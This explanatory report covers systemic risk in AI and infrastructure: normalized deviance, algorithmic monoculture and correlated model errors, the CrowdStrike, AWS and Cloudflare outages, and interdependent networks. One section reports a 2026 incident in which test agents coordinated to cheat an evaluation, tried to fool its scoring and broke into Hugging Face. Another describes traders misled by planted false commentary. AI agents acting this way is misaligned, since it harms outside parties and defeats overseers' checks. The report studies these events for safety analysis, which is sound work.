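- Companies treat each release without a disaster as evidence that the next will be safe.
- Divisions between teams keep warnings from the people who decide.
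- Outside experts fall behind, so the companies largely assess themselves, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

The second cause is a statistical error as well as a cultural one. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Those 24 safe flights rule out only a disaster risk higher than about one in eight per flight, by the rule of thumb used for accident-free reactor-years.

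The argument is plausible, but Barkett and colleagues admit they have no proof. When safety researchers resign or a company rewrites its safety policy, standards may be slipping, or the company may be learning. To tell the difference, Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of these policies. Changes would suggest drift if they follow rivals' releases and learning if they follow new safety findings.

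One of their own sources, a review of 33 studies, found the same drift in every industry it covered, including aviation, which became far safer over the same decades. Drift in a company is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show that a disaster is likely.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI let METR's investigators read the records of about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning.

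In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a known flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models concluded that some tasks were impossible, and that OpenAI thinks this led them to cheat.

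All the agents fetched software from the same internal store. Some that were stuck found traces of other agents there and began leaving messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had a way to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that the scoring system would examine their records and reject such answers. Hundreds then worked on ways to fool the scoring system, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI had not included the check they were trying to evade, so they could have passed by submitting the data.

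There had been warnings when an agent gained administrator's control of the store on 26 June and when heavy traffic from agents put it out of action on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused a number of tests, worked on the weakness that had given agents control and switched to a fresh copy of the store. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages through the new copy. OpenAI had treated the outage as a problem and acted on it, so this is not a clear case of normalized deviance, but the new store still allowed agents to find one another. METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so its report does not establish how much the staff should have foreseen.

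METR's evidence also has an unusual weakness, because AI agents did much of the analysis. The three investigators had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR caught several mistakes in the agents' work and could not rule out that the model had misled it. It is less certain of its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones.

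### Was it an accident?

Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) recalls that some experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". Unlike the valves at Three Mile Island, the agents in the OpenAI incident pursued a goal, at least in the sense that they kept trying new methods of reaching the same result. Pursuing a goal in this sense does not require feelings or experiences.

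One reason to call the incident a normal accident is that it required several small faults. Many tasks were impossible, the agents misunderstood the scoring, the store did not keep its users apart, and some agents had enough computing time to run for days. None of these alone would have led to Hugging Face. The store also fits Perrow's description of a component with more than one function, since it supplied software and, unintentionally, carried messages. The agents' mistaken expectation of a safeguard made matters worse by giving them a reason to continue after they had the data. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune that no human was in the loop and nobody intended the incident.

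The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a student released to measure the size of the early internet. An error in the program disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the network. The essay argues that society should welcome such accidents while the damage is small, because they show where to prepare. The comparison fits the lack of intent to cause harm, but it fits the mechanism less well, because the agents changed their methods when something failed, while the worm spread by repeating the same steps.

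That difference supports the case against. Perrow's argument is about faults that coincide by chance, but a combination too unlikely to worry about as a coincidence may be easy to find by searching. In the illustration of a plant with 1,000 parts, about 166 of the 166 million groups of three parts could defeat the safeguards. If each part is faulty on 1% of days, independently of the others, a dangerous group will fail together about once in 16 years. If 1,200 agents could try out groups of three at random, they would need about a million attempts between them to find a dangerous one, or some 830 each.

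The incident was also slower than a normal accident. The agents had exchanged messages for more than two days before they found a serious way into Hugging Face, so anyone reading the messages would have had time to stop them. But in the last stage, once one agent had shown that the method worked, participation among agents on the message board rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours.

Others think the cause was ordinary engineering. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the break-in a systems problem more than an alignment problem and objects to dramatic descriptions of the agents. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told *Scientific American* that the test was not unusual, and that the models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. If better isolation would have prevented the break-in, Perrow might have classed it with Challenger and Chernobyl,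 as an avoidable accident that followed large mistakes.

Aristotle's example of the traveller helps resolve part of the disagreement. Pirates who carry a man to Aegina act on purpose, but his arrival there is still an accident because he was going somewhere else. In the same way, the break-in was an accident for OpenAI, whether or not the agents acted on purpose. It fits Perrow's narrower idea of an accident less well, because the agents found and combined weaknesses that, in his theory, combine by coincidence. Leveson's account fits better because it is about whether the people in charge could keep the system within its limits, and here they relied on the agents being separated when they were not.

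Stronger barriers and fewer shared components should make another break-in unlikely if this one was a coincidence of faults. But if agents will search for a way round each new barrier, their owners also need to change what the agents try to do. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026), researchers said better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to examine the agents' "motives" and how training and deployment produced those motives. METR's own investigation of the break-in did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

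## Shared models and correlated errors, from 2021

AI agents built on the same model tend to fail together, and the same may be true of separate companies that buy the same model. Monoculture is the use of the same algorithm, or very similar ones, by many independent decision-makers. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest if every field holds the same crop. Computer security specialists later borrowed it for networks in which every machine runs the same software. In both settings the danger is a rare shock. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without such a shock.

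### A better algorithm with worse results

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Neither firm knows how good the candidates are. Each firm can have its own reviewer rank them or use a software vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every customer. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

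Suppose three candidates, Ana, Ben and Cal, would be worth $100,000, $10,000 and nothing to whichever firm hired them. A reviewer usually ranks them in that order but mistakenly puts Ana last one time in five. The software makes this mistake only one time in ten. If both firms use reviewers, Ana goes unhired only when both reviewers put her last, which happens 4% of the time. If both firms use the software, one mistake puts her last at both, so she goes unhired 10% of the time.

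The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires, depending on what it and its rival use.

| | Rival uses a reviewer | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses a reviewer** | $53,000 | $49,500 |
| **Firm uses the software** | $58,500 | $50,000 |

The software is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms use it, and each ends up with $50,000 on average instead of $53,000. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower. The paradox appears in this example if the software's error rate is between 4% and about 10.6%. Below 4%, both firms gain from the software. Above 10.6%, a firm whose rival uses the software does better to keep its own reviewer.

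Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version for two firms. Under two conditions, for any level of accuracy among reviewers, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that leaves both worse off. One condition is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. The other is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, the first choice in either ranking is better, on average, than the second choice in the same ranking. A firm that hires second from a shared ranking has to take the second choice, whereas a separate ranking may put somebody else first.

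These conditions often hold, but not always. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a list makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, the firm that hires second can do better by using the same list as its rival.

The losses also tend to be small. In one of Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that firms that choose rankings in their own interest always achieve at least half of the best possible total, provided that no candidate has negative value and the rankings are more often right than wrong about any two candidates. So the 2021 theorem is better evidence that monoculture can do harm without a shock than that the harm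 will be large. Because nothing breaks, the harm might be hard to notice.

### Errors that do not cancel

The hiring example involves only two decisions. When many judgements are combined, as in a market price, errors in different directions partly cancel. Correlation between the errors reduces this benefit, and a short calculation shows by how much.

Suppose *N* models each make an error with variance *σ*², and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *N*². There are *N* variances of *σ*² each. There are also *N*(*N* − 1) ways to pair one model with another, counting both orders, and each pair adds a covariance of *ρσ*². The result is

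[*Nσ*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *N*² = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

The first term shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. The second does not contain *N*, so adding models never reduces it. If *ρ* is positive, one can think of each error as a private part, with variance (1 − *ρ*)*σ*², plus a shared part, with variance *ρσ*². The private parts are too high in some models and too low in others, so they cancel. The shared part is the same in all of them. In the same way, if a hundred thermometers from one faulty batch all read a degree too high, their average is a degree too high as well. (The formula given earlier for a hundred firms is this one multiplied by *N*².)

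*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measures this for AI models in a trading exercise. The variance for a single model was 0.021, of which averaging cannot remove 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48.

| Number of models | Variance of the average | If the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
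| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

Most of the possible benefit comes from the first few models. Even a thousand of these models would do only about as well as two independent ones.

### Traders that read the same commentary

Ross and colleagues obtained these figures by giving seven language models 64 descriptions of a market. The descriptions varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. For each description, they averaged five answers from each model about how much to buy or sell. They then subtracted the part of the trading that the gap explained, because buying an underpriced asset or selling an overpriced one pushes its price towards its true value. The remainder could be a response to the trend or a general tendency of the model. They measured how closely these remainders agreed in each of the 21 pairs of models.

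The better two models scored on general tests of ability, the more closely they agreed, and whether they shared a provider made no significant difference. If that is right, a bank that buys its models from two leading companies gains less independence than it probably expects.

The finding about providers is weak, because at most four of the 21 pairs can be from the same company. The link with ability is stronger, but each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could affect much of the result. Weak models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with every other model even if all the models had the same tendencies.

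The floor is *ρ* multiplied by *σ*², so a higher correlation does not by itself mean a higher floor. If the correlation is twice as high among better models but their remainders have half the variance, the floor stays the same. Ross and colleagues recognise this, but they measured the correlation, not the floor, across levels of ability.

Their second experiment simulated a market in one asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random. The others were copies of a single AI model and saw a rough estimate of the true value. With each of the three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. When the information was sound, the agents' agreement helped because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

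In the third experiment, every AI trader also read the same eight pieces of market commentary in each round. Ordinary commentary, some of it optimistic and some pessimistic, did little damage. When all eight pieces instead falsely claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30% too high, and AI traders made up the whole market, the average distance between the price and the true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all three had done so every time with ordinary commentary.

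But the false commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. The experiment therefore shows what happens when many agents follow the same bad instruction, which is a real danger, but it is weaker evidence about how they would reason from misleading news without instructions. Each condition had only three runs, compared with five in the second experiment. Each market contained copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture would have done better. Ross and colleagues also didn't test the formula's prediction that the problem persists as the number of traders grows.

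The title's claim about better models therefore combines two separate results. Better models agreed more closely in the first experiment, and agreement did harm in the third. No experiment compared markets that differed only in the ability of their AI traders.

### Why models fail together

Similar correlations appear outside finance. In 2022, *Picking on the Same Person* extended the idea of monoculture from identical algorithms to systems with shared parts, such as the same training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than independent programs would have. A majority vote of five programs gave less than half the improvement that independence would have allowed. For example, if each program fails 10% of the time, a majority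 of five independent programs fails less than 1% of the time. With less than half of that improvement, the failure rate stays above 5%.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two reasons why models trained on the same data fail the same person. One is that the data may include no one like that person. Suppose several banks train credit models on one set of records, and 1% of sound borrowers have unusual finances, perhaps because they have just moved from another country. The chance that the records include none of this group is 37% with a sample of 100 sound borrowers and below 1% with 500. If the group is missing, every model might refuse all of its members, and training more models on the same records would not help.

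In other cases the data contain the answer, but a model misses it because of random choices during training. Retraining with new random choices can then produce a model that is right about a person the first model got wrong. Cohen and colleagues prove that for a certain class of learning methods, the chance that all the models fail the same person falls exponentially with the number of models. So retraining on one dataset may be an easy way to get some diversity, but not for people whom the dataset leaves out.

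Developers also train new models on the outputs of older ones. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that models with the same "teacher" come to share weaknesses. In one group of eight models, sharing a teacher reduced the average number of different attacks needed to compromise them all from 5.4 to 4.1. A company can create this problem internally by building all its agents on similar models, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls "monoculture collapse".

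### Do people copy the errors?

If AI models make the same mistakes, people who consult them might start making them too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro first asked three models from different companies to forecast 568 questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, averaging three such forecasts is worth about as much as 1.2 independent ones.

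This figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because they faced the same outcomes. Spiro notes that the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

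Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what the AI models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro detected no AI influence.

This is only partly reassuring, because the test had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than the best model's, so they had little reason to copy an AI. The timing is a bigger problem, because Spiro compared the last forecasts before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when none of the three AI models existed yet. People could have picked up similar errors from an earlier model, but they had only a few months to do it.

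Spiro also compared errors by topic and found that, before ChatGPT, people already tended to overestimate probabilities on the same topics as the later models, most of all in technology. The comparison covers only five topics, but it fits the idea that the models learned these errors from human writing. If so, asking an AI for a second opinion may repeat a common human mistake. The pattern also means that people's errors were not independent before AI arrived.

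### Mass selling by AI advisers

Shared opinions need not lead to a crash, even if millions of people act on them. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI advisers that manage clients' investments in 20 large American companies, using share returns from 1990 to 2022. The advisers relied on a few AI providers, and 80% of clients used the largest one. Kohli calculated that the advisers' opinions were equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients they had. Spreading the clients evenly across a very large number of providers would have raised the figure only to 3.5.

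Kohli expected this to make the whole market fall further in bad weeks, but it did not. An opinion about shares usually moves money from one company to another, so it can make a particular share too popular without causing investors to leave the market. The mass selling came from automatic safety rules. Some advisers sold when prices became more volatile, and others halved a client's holdings after a loss of 15%. All of them checked these rules daily and acted immediately. In the worst periods they pushed the market down 1.5 to 1.9 times as much as advisers with the same opinions who reviewed each client once a month, on different days. The firms that stopped buying during the Flash Crash also had sensible rules that did damage when many firms applied them at once.

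The most effective remedies in the simulation were three rule changes that together reduced the severe falls by 63%: giving clients different selling thresholds, spreading sales over several days and limiting the advisers' share of trading. Using a wider range of AI providers had almost no effect on these falls.

The distribution of clients among providers did matter when one provider made a mistake. A false, pessimistic signal from a provider with 80% of clients pushed the market down by 1.05%, while the same error at one of ten equal providers pushed it down by 0.19%. If the false signal reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2 or 1.3%, whether there was one dominant provider or ten equal ones.

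*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that backups and error detection reduce only the risks that agents do not share, so shared risks have to be prevented. Its numbers are illustrative, but the variance formula leads to the same conclusion. Judging by Kohli's simulation, the shared element to change may be a selling rule rather than the AI model.

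Kohli also simulated real crises with AI advisers managing a tenth of the market. The advisers deepened the crash of early 2020 from about 40% to about 48%, but made the low point of the 2008 crisis slightly less severe because they had sold early and were buying again before prices reached the bottom. These are one researcher's simulations, and they use correlated random numbers for the advisers' opinions, not the output of language models. Kohli took the correlation from Ross and colleagues, so Kohli's estimate of two independent investors does not confirm theirs.

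### A defence of monoculture

Raghavan has since defended monoculture against many of its critics. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) begins with the objection that if all employers use one algorithm, a person it ranks badly will never find work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm does not change how many people find work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm.

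Using separate algorithms does not by itself make a given applicant more likely to get a job. All 90 algorithms are unlikely to rank the same person in the bottom ten, but an applicant can miss out without being in anyone's bottom ten. If every algorithm ranks a person second and each firm has a different favourite, that person gets no job. Hedden and Raghavan check the point with three candidates and two firms. If nothing is known about the algorithms, so that every ranking is equally likely, a given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible cases with a shared algorithm and in 12 of 36 with separate ones, which is one in three either way.

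A shared algorithm might still reject the same ten people every year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will account for new qualifications and recent work, and that several separate algorithms can also reject the same people repeatedly. This answer is reasonable for a good algorithm but less reassuring for one with a lasting bias against some group. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms can then give members of that group a better chance.

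Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that separate algorithms bring more information into the market, as separate reviewers do in the example of Ana. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with independent rankings hired better people than firms that shared an ordinary algorithm, but firms did best when they shared an algorithm that averaged everybody's estimates. They admit that such an algorithm may be too expensive to build. They also point out that real algorithms are not independent, so separate ones offer less variety than they would in theory.

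They expect competition to limit the damage, since a firm can profit by finding good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. That depends on firms trying to be different. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which AI models kept making similar choices in coordination games even when the rewards favoured making different choices, while human players diverged. People still decide which software a firm buys, but the incentive to differ may be weaker where AI agents make more of the decisions.

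Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the objection that exploration may stop in a monoculture. Suppose the better of two restaurants has a bad first week. If everyone relies on the same reviews, nobody goes back, so no new reviews correct the mistake. If people rely on several separate sets of reviews, at least one group may keep eating there. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, groups with separate information were collectively more likely to identify the better option. A shared algorithm could solve this by sometimes recommending a restaurant it has little information about, but few diners want a meal that is probably worse so that later customers can learn from it.

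### From jobs to outages

The argument about jobs depends on the number of jobs being fixed. When one candidate misses out on a job, another gets it, so the number of people left out is always the same and its variance is zero, however closely the algorithms agree.

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if every firm hires anybody who scores above a set threshold, more people would find work with separate algorithms than with a shared one. But they argue that this is only because the example assumes more jobs, and that nobody has shown that separate algorithms create jobs.

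That is a good reply for hiring, but it is weaker for lending, where a bank can often approve one more sound borrower without refusing another. Suppose ten banks each wrongly refuse 10% of sound borrowers. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same sound borrower is one in ten billion. If they share a model and make the same errors, the chance is one in ten, even though each bank refuses the same number of people in both cases.

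Outages differ even more from the hiring case. When a hospital loses its records, no other hospital gains them, so there is no fixed number of failures to share out. Hedden and Raghavan show that a shared hiring algorithm may change who loses without changing how many do. In an outage, a shared system changes how many lose on any one day, even if the average stays the same, as in the example of a hundred firms.

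They rightly warn against judging hiring algorithms by a quick comparison with crop failure. The comparison suits outages much better, because the number of systems that can fail, like the number of fields a disease can destroy, is not fixed.

Competition is also less likely to help. A firm with an unusual supplier may win customers on the day its rivals stop working, but such days are rare, and the disadvantages of being different last all year. Much of the benefit also goes to other people, a problem Schwarcz also sees in finance. The guarantee of at least half the best possible result does not apply here, because Kleinberg and colleagues proved it for the total value of the people hired, not for services that fail together.

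The shared algorithm that averages every firm's estimates makes the best hiring decisions in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations because it combines the firms' information. But if all the firms get their rankings from one such service, none of them can rank candidates when it goes down.

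## Outages of shared cloud and security software, 2017 to 2026

On 28 February 2017, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, mistyped a command and removed so many servers that the storage service took more than four hours to recover, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017). Slack, Trello and many other online services had trouble at the same time because they ran on AWS, King reported in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (2017).

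Three later failures, at CrowdStrike in 2024 and at AWS and Cloudflare in 2025, are unusually well documented because each company published a detailed technical report. The reports are the companies' own accounts, so they are better evidence of what the software did than of whether staff should have prevented the failures.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early when a computer boots so that malicious software cannot load before it. CrowdStrike regularly sends every copy of Falcon small files describing new patterns of attack to look for.

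In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern. Its definition listed 21 pieces of information to check, but Falcon supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed for months because the tests and the first four pattern files that CrowdStrike sent out had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard accepts anything, so Falcon did not have to look for the missing item.

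On 19 July a new file required a specific value in the 21st place. CrowdStrike's automatic validator approved it because the definition specified 21 items. Falcon's list had no 21st item, so Falcon read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows. The definition had misdescribed the program, much like the specifications that Brian Cantwell Smith warned about in 1985.

The new file did so much damage because every customer's computers received it at nearly the same time. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. It introduced new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but neither precaution covered pattern files. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one computer in a thousand, it would have crashed about 8,500 machines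 instead of 8.5 million.

Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all such devices. The effects were far larger than that share suggests because many organisations that run critical services use CrowdStrike.

Hospitals are the best-measured example. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. The researchers found them through regular scans of hospitals' internet services, which they had set up to detect ransomware attacks. Probably few of the disruptions would have happened anyway, since with one of their two methods they detected an average of six interruptions a day in the preceding two weeks and 128 on the day of the update.

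The researchers identified 239 of the 1,098 affected services as directly relevant to patients, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. More than half of the 1,098 were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. The researchers observed the services from outside, so they could not see whether staff had found ways to keep working, and they did not measure harm to patients. All the hospitals used the same brand of record-keeping software, so the 34% figure may not apply to American hospitals in general.

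Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed, because many crashed again on restarting before they could download the correction. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that CrowdStrike's support staff told one customer to try restarting up to 15 times. If restarting failed, somebody had to repair each machine by hand, often because the central system for administering computers had crashed too. Many disks were encrypted, and technicians might have to type in a long recovery key for each one. The CyberWire pointed out that an organisation might have stored those keys on the computers that had crashed.

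Delta Air Lines ran more than half its systems on Windows and had to repair and restart each affected system manually. The system that matches crews to flights took the longest to restore. Delta and its regional partners cancelled more than 3,500 flights in two days, according to CIO Dive. Of the hospital services that Tully and colleagues timed, about 58% were back within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than two days.

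### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

AWS's most popular region, or group of data centres, is in Northern Virginia. Many services there, including AWS's own, keep information in a database called DynamoDB. Programs find the database's numerical address by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS). On the night of 19 October 2025, two automated processes together erased DynamoDB's DNS entry.

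AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, listing which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently in separate locations and put the plans into effect. Having three means that updates can continue if one fails. That night, events happened in this order:

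1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into long delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat its check, which was out of date by then.
4. The other Enactor began its routine deletion of very old plans. One of these was now in use, so deleting it left the entry with no addresses at all.

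The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. The fault was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on the order in which processes acted. Perrow's warning about safeguards applies because the extra copies that protected against the loss of an Enactor also made it possible for two of them to interfere with each other.

Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but the region did not return to normal until 2:20 the next afternoon, more than 14 hours after the failure began. The delay came mostly from systems that depended on DynamoDB. One of them manages the physical machines that host customers' virtual servers. It has to renew a kind of lease on each machine every few minutes, which it could not do without the database. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts expired before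 it could finish them. It queued them again and stopped making progress.

AWS calls this "congestive collapse". As a simplified example, suppose an office can answer ten letters an hour in order of arrival. A letter is void after two hours, and its sender then posts another. If 100 letters arrive together, the office answers 20 in time. It spends the next eight hours on the 80 void letters, while replacements pile up behind them and become void too. To recover, the office has to throw the pile away and accept only as many new letters as it can answer. AWS's engineers did roughly this at 4:14 a.m., when they restricted incoming work and restarted some of the machines to empty their queues. They had no set procedure for this situation and moved carefully to avoid making it worse.

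New virtual servers could then start, but a backlog in another system left many without a network connection. These servers alternately failed and passed automatic health checks, which kept removing equipment, some of it working, from service and putting it back. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

Virtual servers that were already running kept running throughout. Customers who had copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could use them, though the copies fell behind. But in every AWS region, some users of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not run queries for about an hour and a half because the service checked their permissions in Northern Virginia.

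### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for its customers' websites and filters out attacks. One of its filters is a machine learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing the features it uses. A database query creates this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to all the machines in its network.

On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare changed a database's permissions so that users could see the details of more tables. A query used to build a file for Cloudflare's traffic software did not specify which set of tables to read, so it began to return duplicates. The file grew from about 60 features to more than 200. According to Cloudflare (2025), the software had set aside memory for only 200 features and failed when it loaded the larger file. Visitors to many websites got an error page.

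Unlike CrowdStrike's program, Cloudflare's checked the length of its list, and the check worked. But the program had no safe way to continue when the file failed the check. It could, for example, have kept using the previous file, which engineers eventually restored to fix the problem.

The AI model itself did not malfunction. Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software. That version did not crash, but it scored every visitor as a bot, so websites that blocked bots turned people away. Both versions read the same file, so running two of them protected neither group of customers.

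ThousandEyes (2025) reported that the outage affected X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services. OpenAI and Anthropic train separate models, but a firm that used one company as a backup for the other may have had problems with both at once.

Diagnosis took most of the time. Cloudflare was updating its database gradually, so the query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part and a good one otherwise. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence, and this made some staff suspect an attack even more. Staff stopped the bad files a little over three hours after the first errors. A rush of people logging in then overloaded the customer control panel. Cloudflare declared everything normal at 17:06 UTC, ending its worst outage since 2019.

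### Why recovery took so long

In all three cases, correcting the original fault was only part of the work.

| Outage | Fault corrected after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 1 hour 18 minutes | About 99% of machines back ten days later |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | Complete after 14 hours 32 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours 10 minutes | Complete after about 5 hours 45 minutes |

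In some outages, people needed the failed system to repair it or to find out what was happening. At AWS, engineers had to restore some internal tools before they could make much more progress. AWS customers could not open support requests for almost three hours. The support centre had moved to another region as planned, but one component sent it wrong account information. The designers had prepared for that component to fail, but not for it to send wrong information. Most of Cloudflare's customers could not log in to its control panel because the login page relied on Cloudflare's own test for telling people from bots, which had failed. In 2017, AWS could not update its status page for two hours because the page's controls relied on the storage service that had stopped.

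Lack of practice was another reason. AWS routinely replaces individual servers, but by 2017 it had not fully restarted the relevant parts of its storage service in its larger regions for many years. Those parts had grown enormously since their last full restart, so restarting them took longer than expected.

### Two networks that need each other

Several of these failures involved systems that depended on each other, such as the computers and the administration system that was supposed to repair them. The physicists Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues studied a simple version of this problem in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (preprint 2009, published in *Nature* in 2010). They consider two networks of equal size, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station powers one computer, and that computer controls the station, so neither works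 without the other.

To keep working, a node (a station or a computer) also has to belong to its network's core, the one large group of nodes that can still reach each other. Suppose an accident destroys some power stations. The computers that depend on them stop, which cuts other computers off from the core of the control network. The stations that relied on those computers then stop too, which breaks up the power network further. This continues until no more nodes fail or none are left.

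The mathematics is easiest to follow for one network first. Suppose each node has *k* links on average, placed at random, and a share *p* of the nodes survives the accident. Let *P* be the share of all nodes that end up in the core. A surviving node belongs to the core if at least one of its links leads to another core node. It has *kP* such links on average, and the chance that it has none is *e*<sup>−*kP*</sup>. Therefore

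*P* = *p*(1 − *e*<sup>−*kP*</sup>).

With two networks, the node needs a link to the core in its own network, and its partner needs one in the other. The links in the two networks are independent, so the same factor appears twice:

*P* = *p*(1 − *e*<sup>−*kP*</sup>)<sup>2</sup>.

For an average of four links, the two equations give these results:

| Nodes lost in the accident | Core of a single network | Core of the pair |
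|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually and keeps some core until 75% of its nodes are gone. The pair of networks does only slightly worse at first, but it collapses completely somewhere between losses of 38% and 39%. Just before the collapse, its core still contains nearly a third of all nodes.

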